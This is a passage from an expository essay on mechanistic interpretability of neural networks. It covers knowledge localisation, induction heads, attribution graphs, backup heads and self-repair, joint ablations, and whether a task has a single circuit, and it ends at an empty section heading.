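The traced location also depends on how the prompt is phrased. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16 when the wording is "is in the middle of", to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that formulas and verbal descriptions of a general rule peak in layers 2–4 of GPT-J, while instances of the rule peak in layers 13–15. A claim about where a model stores a piece of knowledge therefore has to specify which prompts count as asking for it.

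Tracing and editing sometimes agree. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing scores and editing success rise and fall together across layers (a correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the correlation is only 0.33, because edits still work in later layers where tracing scores have dropped. Three localisation methods agreed on Dream, so measurement error in the tracing is unlikely to explain the low correlation. The LLaDA figure compares profiles across all layers, so tracing could still be useless for picking a layer for a single fact.

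Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, propose a reason for the mismatch. For 2,000 facts in each of two models, they searched for a minimal set of layers that must process the subject before the model can give the right answer, and fed the skipped layers activations from a different subject. The sets had 5.9 members on average in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial encoding as one. Gaps of at least one layer appeared in 33% of the sets in LLaMA and 79% in Qwen. If recall needs several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, wherever the fact is stored.

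In more than 80% of cases the search also found an alternative set of layers, usually longer and deeper, that gave the same answer. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models use these alternatives in ordinary runs or only when an experimenter blocks the usual route.

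## What the successful circuit explanations have in common

Factual recall is a hard case for localisation, but researchers have explained some other behaviours fairly well. Whether we can draw general lessons from those successes depends on the older question of when we can understand a system by studying its parts.

### Decomposition and near-decomposable systems

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe two strategies scientists use to find mechanisms, drawing mostly on biology and psychology. Decomposition breaks a capacity into simpler operations, or a system into parts, and localisation assigns the operations to the parts. Both are heuristics, because they assume that the system has parts with fairly separate jobs. The assumption makes the search manageable, but it can be false.

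Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies this scheme to deep networks (XAI is short for explainable AI). A researcher can start by breaking the network down by function, for example by supposing that recognising a face requires finding eyes and a nose, or by structure, such as layers and neurons. The two breakdowns should eventually match. Localisation then requires evidence that something in the network carries out each proposed operation. An optional last step, recomposition, is to build a model from the proposed parts and check whether it behaves like the original.

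Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described in the 1960s the kind of system for which this works. In a near-decomposable system, the parts fall into groups that interact strongly inside and weakly across. Simon was interested in how such systems change over time, but a static example is enough here. Suppose a behaviour depends on four parts. Each diagonal entry below is what a part contributes alone, and each off-diagonal entry is what a pair adds when both parts are working:

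| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | 1 |

If we count each pair once, the whole system scores $4 \times 1 + 2 \times 4 + 4 \times 0.1 = 12.4$. Studying the parts singly estimates this score poorly. Each part scores 1 alone, for a total of 4, while removing each part in turn lowers the score by 5.2, for a total of 20.8. Studying the groups {A, B} and {C, D} is more accurate. Each group scores 6 alone, and removing it lowers the score by 6.4, so the totals are 12 and 12.8, both close to 12.4.

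If the off-diagonal entries are all 0.1 instead, the system scores 4.6, and studying single parts is only about 13% off in either direction. If they are all 4, the system scores 28 and no grouping helps, because the two groups run separately score only 12 in total. So single parts are the right unit when all interactions are weak, and groups are the right unit when the strong interactions stay inside them. In a neural network, the researcher has to find those groups.

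Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, think researchers should investigate large networks roughly as biologists investigate organisms, by combining many methods in one systematic search. They discuss the objection that networks are too distributed to decompose, and reply that decomposability is a matter of degree, that the relevant parts needn't be neurons or layers, and that only serious attempts will show how far a given network can be decomposed.

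Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and question whether a network has one true decomposition. For example, when researchers make a sparse autoencoder larger, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, and nothing obvious determines which version is correct. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. This seems right to me but incomplete, because it still allows for many bad decompositions.

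 In the table above, grouping A with C and B with D predicts a score of 4.2 for the whole system instead of 12.4.

### Curve detectors

Kästner and Crook's main example of success comes from vision. Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found a group of neurons that respond to curves. To work out what each neuron did, they synthesised the image that activated it most. They then sorted the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families, such as lines, colour contrasts and curves, and followed the weights backwards from the curve detectors. Early neurons that respond to stripes at one angle feed neurons that respond to rough lines. These feed detectors for lines and simple curves, which feed the full curve detectors.

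The team also tested a rival explanation, that the neurons recognised a few familiar curved objects. They ruled it out with synthetic images, which showed that the neurons responded to curves whatever their colour or fill. Finally, the team recomposed the circuit by hand-setting the weights of an artificial version, which responded very similarly to the original. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, since a wrong account of the circuit would probably have failed it.

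The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, yet a few sentences are enough to describe it. One reason is that many of its neurons are the same detector rotated to different angles, so a single description can cover several of them.

### Induction heads

In language models, the neatest example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, use a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The model should predict "Sally". In an idealised version, two attention heads in different layers do this as follows:

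1. At "Sally", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and copies "Aunt" into the residual stream. It uses separate directions for this, so later components can distinguish "the previous token was Aunt" from "this token is Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head computes a query from the current token. Its keys read the directions that the earlier head wrote to. The query therefore matches the key at "Sally", because the token before "Sally" was "Aunt".
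3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Sally".

If $e(w)$ is the encoding of token $w$, and different tokens have perpendicular encodings of length 1, the match between the current position $t$ and an earlier position $s$ is

$$\text{score}(t, s) = e(w_t) \cdot e(w_{s-1})$$

The score for position $s$ is 1 if the token before it is the same as the current token, and 0 otherwise. The head multiplies the scores by a constant $\beta$, applies softmax to get attention weights $\alpha_{t,s}$, and outputs $\sum_s \alpha_{t,s}\, e(w_s)$. With $\beta = 10$ and one match among 20 positions, the matching position gets $e^{10}/(e^{10}+19)$, or 99.9%, of the weight.

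Researchers call step 2 the query-key circuit, which determines where to look, and step 3 the output-value circuit, which determines what to copy. Many consider induction heads a building block of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. The formula makes the same prediction for every pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so one explanation covers an enormous number of inputs.

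### Tracing the capital of Texas

An induction head moves information that is already in the prompt. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model needs information from its weights, and probably has to combine two facts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time, arrives at "Austin".

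The researchers used attribution graphs, a method from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that is trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks using features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to many later ones. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. It doesn't reproduce the outputs perfectly, so the researchers add "error nodes" that contain whatever is missing on the given prompt. They also keep the attention weights from the original run.

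Keeping the attention weights fixed makes the graph much simpler. Setting normalisation aside, the input to feature $j$ becomes a sum:

$$\text{input}_j = \sum_i a_i\, w_{ij} + \text{contributions from tokens and error nodes}$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of an earlier feature and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to $j$ on this prompt. Each term $a_i w_{ij}$ is an edge in the graph. The researchers then remove the weak nodes and edges, label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

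In the main path for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. "Capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. Both the "Texas" features and the capital-naming features activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin".

This is a path through the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it in the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. In the most convincing test, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the "California" features. They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

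The two-step account is incomplete, however, because the graph also has direct positive connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. The model therefore seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two steps. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like this on almost every prompt they studied.

### How often attribution graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those examples the researchers think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic says that the method captures only part of the computation on short, simple prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools.

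Several kinds of information are missing from the graphs:

- The graph takes attention as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. It would show "Sally" arriving at the second "Aunt" but not the matching that brought it there, which is the interesting part of an induction head.
- Nobody can interpret the error nodes. If an important path runs through them, the trace stops.
- A chain of several steps in the graph may not exist in the original model, even if the imitation gives the same output.
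- The interventions test less than they seem to. The procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final answer.

Researchers at several organisations have since rebuilt the method for small open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Their joint report, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, confirms many of the original findings but also notes that error nodes often block the important paths. It calls the graphs "execution traces" because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. The researchers mention an extension that covers attention, but nobody had yet reproduced it on open models.

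One of their experiments suggests that better imitation won't automatically fix this. They trained a set of transcoders for GPT-2 to match the model's output more closely, and the divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score, which measures how much of the computation runs through features instead of error nodes, fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### Testing some conditions for success

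The curve detectors, the induction heads and the Dallas trace suggest that circuit methods succeed when few parts are active, their effects are roughly additive, each part has the same role on different inputs, and a single token or number measures the behaviour. All four conditions are plausible, but some have better evidence than others.

How easy a circuit is to explain seems to depend more on how many different roles its parts play than on how many parts it has. Having few parts does make a circuit easier to read, but the curve circuit has thousands of connections and is easier to explain than many smaller graphs because the same pattern repeats.

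Additivity is harder to assess. If effects add up, ranking edges by their individual effects should produce a good circuit. Mueller and colleagues tested this on MIB by measuring how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes. A perfect match scores 0, and random circuits score about 0.7. On indirect object identification, exact patching of one edge at a time scored 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. They note that individual effects may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. However, a gradient-based method that also scores edges individually reached 0.01 in Qwen-2.5. They ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain more of the gap than interactions between edges do.

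Attribution graphs are additive partly by construction, because once researchers fix the attention weights, the contributions to a feature have to add up. This is a reasonable trade-off, but the sum is valid only for one prompt because a different prompt has different attention weights.

A 2025 competition based on MIB provides some direct evidence about stable roles. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team noticed that some edges help the model on some examples of a task and hurt it on others. The team filtered out these edges and also changed how it selected the rest. Its circuits matched the full model about as closely as those of the standard gradient method on most tasks, but did much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 (0.45 against 0.14). So removing unstable edges isn't a reliable improvement, at least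 when combined with this change in selection.

The successful examples also show that a component can behave consistently while its role changes with context. An induction head performs the same matching in different texts, but in the indirect object circuit its output points to a repeated name. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas trace also responds to texts about Texan law and government, which is unrelated to its role on that prompt.

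The requirement that one token can measure the behaviour comes mainly from the methods. Lindsey and colleagues worked around it in a study of rhyming couplets, in which the model had to write a second line after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The behaviour spans a whole line, but they could study it because one position and the final word were decisive. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed some features.

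### A good circuit for addition, but no carry

A circuit method may work very well without producing an explanation. On MIB's arithmetic task, with questions such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?", the best methods found circuits in Llama-3.1 with a distance of 0.00 from the full model. The answer is a single token and gradient estimates were good enough to find the edges, so this should be a success by most of the conditions above.

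Mueller and colleagues also looked for the carried 1 that schoolchildren use in addition. For example, if the base input is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, the base sum carries a 1 and the source sum doesn't, so transferring only the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best method achieved the expected result in 66% of cases at the best layer of Llama-3.1, which Mueller and colleagues describe as only faint signs of success. In Gemma-2, the results were at chance. A new method in the 2025 competition did no better on this variable, scoring 65% in Llama-3.1.

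For comparison, the same benchmark includes multiple-choice questions, for which the hypothesis is that a model first works out the position of the right answer and then retrieves the letter at that position. Distributed alignment search located the position variable with 93–96% accuracy at the best layer in three models. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it non-linearly. Arad and colleagues warn that sufficiently flexible non-linear methods can locate variables that aren't in the model, so a high score from such a method wouldn't settle whether the models have a carry variable.

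The circuit score is also less impressive than it looks, because it averages over the share of edges in the circuit. Circuits with more than 20% of the edges account for four-fifths of the score. A method could fail completely on all circuits with fewer than 0.4% of the edges and still get a perfect 0.00 after rounding.

### Operations that apply to any content

The position variable and the induction head both work the same way whatever item they handle, whether it is the letter at position 3 or the token after the last "Aunt". In *Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea draws a distinction that fits these cases. He calls a computational step faithful to content if it leads from true inputs to outputs that are true or likely to be true, and content-specific if it is faithful only because of the particular contents involved.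 For example, someone who infers "Fido barks" directly from "Fido is a dog" is relying on a fact about dogs, and this step gives no guidance about parrots.

The inference from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" is non-content-specific because the same procedure would be right for robins or any other input. It doesn't require variables in the programmer's sense, since it operates on representations of actual sparrows.

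Shea applies the distinction to what a network represents, not to the underlying arithmetic, which works the same way on all numbers. On this view, most steps in a trained network are probably content-specific, because training fits many particular inputs to particular outputs. But Shea mentions evidence that some parts of transformers specialise in relatively general operations, such as attending to the object of a sentence.

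Shea doesn't discuss circuit methods, but one hypothesis based on the distinction is that circuits succeed mainly on operations that work for any content. Induction heads support it, as does the indirect object circuit, which copies whichever name occurs only once. MIB provides weak support too. Distributed alignment search scored 61–84% at the best layer for the country, continent and language of a city, which a model has to learn separately for each city, compared with 93–96% for the position variable. The city test is harder, though, because the intervention must change one attribute and leave the others alone. If the models do use the carry, it counts against the hypothesis, because the rule for carrying is the same for all digits.

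The Dallas trace is a clearer counterexample. The step from Dallas to Texas is highly content-specific, because the model can't use it to work out which state contains Oakland. The step from Texas to Austin is just as specific. Yet Lindsey and colleagues traced both steps and confirmed them by intervening. The curve detectors are another counterexample, because we can infer little about how they should respond to one arrangement of lines from how they respond to another. Shea himself uses the layers of image classifiers, where particular edges lead to particular shapes, as examples of content-specific steps.

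A circuit can explain content-specific computation, but the explanation applies to fewer inputs. Understanding an induction head lets us predict what it will do with any repeated pair. Understanding the Dallas trace doesn't tell us which capital the model would give for Oakland, and the researchers had to produce a second graph to find the features involved. The swap between Texas and California shows that the two prompts share some machinery that can take either state, but we still have to look up the association for each state.

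The choice of method also makes copying look more special than it is, because the operations that appear in a successful circuit depend partly on whether the researcher chose to explain attention or the MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running when they searched for the indirect object circuit, so they were bound to find attention heads that move information. Attribution graphs instead break the MLP blocks into features and leave attention fixed, and they are good at showing associations between particular contents.

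## Components that back each other up or act only together

Many of the experiments described so far change one component at a time and treat the size of the effect as a measure of that component's importance. This works if the effects add up. If they don't, changing components one at a time can make every component look useless, or make each one look responsible for the whole behaviour.

### Gates, votes and shared secrets

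Suppose a few units are all on in the clean run and all off in the corrupted run, and a later unit combines them into an output of 1 or 0. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is on, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are on, and a majority vote of nine needs at least five. A researcher who patches these units will see the following changes in the output:

| Rule | Corrupting one unit | Sum over all units | Restoring one unit | Sum over all units | Changing all units together |
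|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR of two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AND of two | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority of nine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The effects of corrupting each input separately add up to 0 for the OR gate and 2 for the AND gate, although the output can change by only 1. As in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, corrupting inputs one at a time identifies the inputs of an AND gate, while restoring them one at a time identifies those of an OR gate.

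Testing in either direction fails to identify the voting units. When all nine units are on, none of the 255 ways to remove one to four of them changes the result. But if a different prompt turns on only five, each of them looks essential, and their individual effects add up to 5. A unit's measured importance therefore depends on how many of the others are also on for that prompt.

Most circuit discovery methods work by corrupting parts of the network. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that such methods can recover all the inputs of an AND gate, or of a gate that adds its inputs, but not all the inputs of an OR gate. A network can easily implement an OR gate, for example as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. When Conmy and colleagues put an OR gate into a one-layer transformer with two heads, neither ACDC nor two other methods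 found both inputs. ACDC can delete the first input it tests without changing the output, but then has to keep the other. Gradient estimates give both inputs of this formula a score of zero, because it is flat at $x = y = 1$.

Cryptographers have a more extreme example. To split a secret bit into three shares, they choose two shares at random and set the third so that the number of 1s is even if the secret is 0 and odd if it is 1:

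| Secret | Possible shares |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100, 111 |

Any two shares take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often in both rows, so a probe on two shares can't predict the secret better than chance. If a network stored a variable like this, flipping any one share would flip the answer, and a researcher might conclude that each share carries the variable. But copying one or two shares from a run with a different secret would produce that run's answer only half the time, while copying all three would always produce it. The scheme works for any number of shares, and all but one of them together still reveal nothing about the secret.

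### Backup heads and self-repair

The backup name movers in the indirect object circuit look like the second input of an OR gate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much these backups hide the effect of ablating the name movers. Ablating the three name movers in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

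McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters. They ablated whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts by substituting outputs from other prompts. They expected each ablation to lower the leading answer's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since it could also disrupt later layers. The drop was usually smaller. In one example, layer 20 contributed more after they ablated attention layer 18. Later MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

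It is unclear why training would produce components that back each other up, since nobody ablates a model in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off, but the developers of the 7-billion-parameter model hadn't used it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components, which would reward robustness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a theoretical result that, for hierarchically structured data, gradient descent tends to spread predictive power over several components.

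Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on general text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

where both changes concern the logit of the correct next token. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, the rest of the model might restore very little on one token and more than the original contribution on another.

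Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up the remaining logits. This looks like repair, but no other component has taken over the head's job. Normalisation accounted for perhaps 30% of the effect, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

### Replacement or released opposition

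More recent research has questioned how much of the repair is replacement. Suppose head A adds 4 to the right answer's logit, and a later component B always subtracts half of whatever A adds. Together they contribute $4 - 2 = 2$. Ablating A removes a direct contribution of 4, but the logit falls by only 2, because B then subtracts nothing. By the formula above, self-repair is 2, although B never replaced A's function.

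Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general is this release of opposition. They gave four models true and false statements to judge, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal value to the value for the opposite verdict. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 responded along a roughly straight line, and 52 of those 68 opposed the main neurons. A backup that switches on only after a failure should instead do nothing at first and then respond suddenly. Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the steps in between fairly well ($R^2$ from 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven were opponents.

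The team chose the 81 units because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of opposing units may differ elsewhere. But opposition is common in ordinary runs too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the average cosine similarity was about −0.2 (−1 means opposite directions and 1 the same direction). When they strengthened one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction grew. Ablating a layer should therefore also weaken the next layer's correction, which an experimenter could mistake for repair. GPT-2, the standard model for research on backup heads, doesn't show this pattern.

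Both explanations can be partly right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) separately measured the parts of the response to ablation on the indirect object task. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten heads that contributed most to copying the right name triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Heads that normally suppress the answer contributed 0.32 of this, all other components contributed a net 0.51, and normalisation contributed the rest.

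Gupta and colleagues also found less repair in larger models. When they removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, Pythia-410M lost nothing overall, while Pythia-12B lost 0.38 logits. Single ablations may therefore be more informative in larger models, at least on this task. But even Pythia-12B had backups. In a related test, holding its most responsive heads at their normal outputs increased the damage by about 0.30 logits. They suggest that other heads may respond in the opposite direction and partly hide the backups' effect.

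Some heads labelled "backup" don't behave like the second input of an OR gate. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) examined the four backup heads that most resemble name movers and found that three had about the same effect on the answer whether or not the name movers were working. Other backup heads became more important when the team ablated the name movers. One head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

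Redundancy can also disappear during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows two attention heads that help a very small model resolve ambiguous words. After 2,000 training steps, ablating both heads did much more damage than ablating either one, but by the end of training, ablating one particular head did nearly as much damage as ablating both.

Sometimes a search finds no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* removed the circuit it had found for whether something is alive and reran the search on what was left. The best replacement had a faithfulness near zero in all four models. A larger or more diffuse backup could still exist, because the search covered only compact circuits. Removing a circuit also differs from the approach of Chen and colleagues, who study whether several circuits can each perform a task in an intact model.

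### Lesions in brains and connectionist models

Neuroscientists have long faced the same problems when they infer a brain region's function from damage to it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region disrupts a bird's singing at once, but after permanently destroying the same region, researchers find that the bird recovers its song. Sudden silencing also disrupts other regions that depend on normal input from this one, so it exaggerates the region's own role. Ablation in a trained network is closer to sudden silencing, because the weights don't change afterwards.

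Experimenters can also underestimate a component's importance if they silence it alone. In mice, neurons in part of the motor cortex on both sides of the brain show activity that predicts a planned movement before it starts. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, this activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it didn't recover by the end of the wait to move. This suggested that either side can maintain the plan and that the working side can restore the other.

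A double dissociation, in which one patient loses ability X but keeps Y and another loses Y but keeps X, can occur even when X and Y don't depend on separate modules. Neuropsychologists have often relied on double dissociations as evidence of such modules, but in 1995 the psychologist David Plaut described one in an artificial network without them. The network pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Damage to the connections leading to the meaning units did more harm to abstract words, while severe damage to the connections that corrected errors in the meaning pattern did more harm to concrete words, even though the network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word. Lesions of the same size in the same place also had quite different effects, so a single case could be misleading.

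In a language model, two ablations with opposite effects on two tasks are only weak evidence for two separate mechanisms. A researcher would also need to know how each set of components contributes to both tasks in the intact model.

### Joint ablations and what they cost

One reply is that these problems come from a crude test of causation, and that better ones exist. Mueller and colleagues trace the usual test to the philosopher David Lewis. By this test, an event depends on a cause if it happens with the cause and wouldn't have happened without it. But if two stones hit a window at the same moment and either alone would have broken it, the test implies that the breaking depends on neither stone. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the OR gate and the unanimous vote are examples.

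McGrath and colleagues suggest using theories of actual causality, in which a unit can count as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some change to the other units. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern used this idea to define a degree of responsibility, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the unit decisive. Each input of the OR gate gets 1/2. Each voter gets 1/5 in a 9–0 vote, and each voter on the winning side gets 1 in a 5–4 vote. These answers are sensible, but finding $k$ requires searching over combinations of changes.

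Another approach is to measure interactions directly. For two components, the interaction is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of the single effects, which is $1 - 0 = 1$ for the OR gate and $1 - 2 = -1$ for the AND gate. For a larger set $T$, the formula also subtracts everything that smaller sets already explain:

$$I_T = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\, v(A)$$

Here $v(A)$ is the effect of ablating the set $A$. The interactions of all sizes, including the single effects, always add up to the effect of ablating everything. In the unanimous vote of nine, the terms for all sets of up to four units are zero. Each set of five has an interaction of 1, each set of six −5, each set of seven 15, each set of eight −35, and the full set 70. Multiplying by the number of sets of each size gives

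$$126 - 420 + 540 - 315 + 70 = 1$$

The total is right, but the list of interactions is much harder to understand than "at least five of nine".

The number of combinations also grows quickly. In GPT-2 small, a complete search would need this many ablations for each prompt:

| Size of set | Attention heads (144) | Edges (32,491) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 32,491 |
| 2 | 10,296 | 528 million |
| 3 | 487,344 | 5.7 trillion |
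| 5 | 481 million | $3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Any | $2 \times 10^{43}$ | about $10^{9781}$ |

At 1,000 runs per second, testing every set of five heads would take under six days, but testing every set of three edges would take about 180 years. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that exact control of interactions is intractable for the models researchers most want to understand.

Shortcuts work if the researcher already knows some of the components. Gong and colleagues start with a known set and rank the other components by how much their ablation effects grow once that set is removed. For each prompt, this takes two runs per candidate plus two reference runs. With the name movers removed from GPT-2 small, the method ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The ranking also agreed with a separate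 measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also depends on the starting set, and in the vote of nine it would find nothing until the researcher had removed four voters.

We could also ablate large groups of heads at random. If nine of GPT-2's heads all supported the same output, ablating a random half of all the heads would remove at least five of those nine half of the time. But this would also break much of the rest of the model, which can make the results hard to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference on the indirect object task by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is working but push towards the wrong name when it isn't.

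Interaction scores can also be used, with less computation, to find out when single effects are unreliable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do this by comparing the effects of patching each head in both directions. Restoring one name mover raised the logit difference by 2.58, the largest effect of any head, but corrupting it lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which put it twelfth. The heads that detect the repeated name had almost no effect when restored but ranked among the top 26 when corrupted. Across all heads, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A gap between the two directions is a sign that a single ranking will miss something, though it doesn't show which components interact. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list the absence of dormant parallel circuits among the assumptions behind patching. None of the ten interpretability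 papers they examined had a section stating such assumptions.

Researchers can make interactions smaller by choosing clean and corrupted prompts that are more alike, but then they may miss parts of the mechanism. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of introducing unrelated ones, the rankings in GPT-2 small almost agreed, with a correlation of 0.92. But all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26, because both prompts now contained a repeated name.

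## Whether a behaviour has a single circuit

Redundancy in a network also raises the question of whether a behaviour has a single circuit. Researchers usually write about "the" circuit for a task, as if a model had one mechanism for it that a good enough search would find. Chen and colleagues call this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis. It holds that a unique or nearly unique part of the network carries out each function.

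Common ways of scoring circuits build in the assumption that a behaviour has a single circuit. Some benchmarks score a method by how much it recovers of a reference circuit, which comes from a transformer compiled from a known program or was found by hand in earlier research. A method that found a different but equally good circuit would get a low score. Other benchmarks, including MIB, reward circuits that match the model with few edges, which makes most sense if ever smaller circuits converge on the same core.

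### Two circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues went looking for rivals. They used DiscoGP, which works like edge pruning but sets the excluded edges to zero. A circuit that works under this harsher condition, which they call a sheaf, has to do the task on its own. Each edge $e$ has a trainable number $l_e$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into a value between 0 and 1 that says how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. After finding one circuit $R$, they ran the search again with an extra penalty:

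$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the whole graph. The rest of the loss favours circuits that do the task, use few edges, and leave the rest of the model unable to do it. Each edge reused in the second search adds a penalty to the loss.

On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
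|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 of their 2,351 edges, or 4.1%, roughly twice the 46 or so that two random sets of the same sizes would share. They differ less in their components. Each circuit includes about 70% of the model's components, and 64% of the components in either circuit are in both. On other tasks, mostly grammatical agreement, pairs of accurate circuits shared 5–11% of their edges. The penalty lowers the overlap, since circuits from two runs without it on the indirect object task shared 18.5% of their edges.

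Chen and colleagues argue that both circuits are active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which become active after damage. The last row of the table gives a reason to doubt this. About 93% of B's edges lie outside A, so if B were a separate mechanism working alongside A, removing A should leave it mostly intact. But with A removed, the rest of the model performs at chance. Either both circuits depend heavily on the 96 edges they share, or B works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

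### Twenty circuits and three edges

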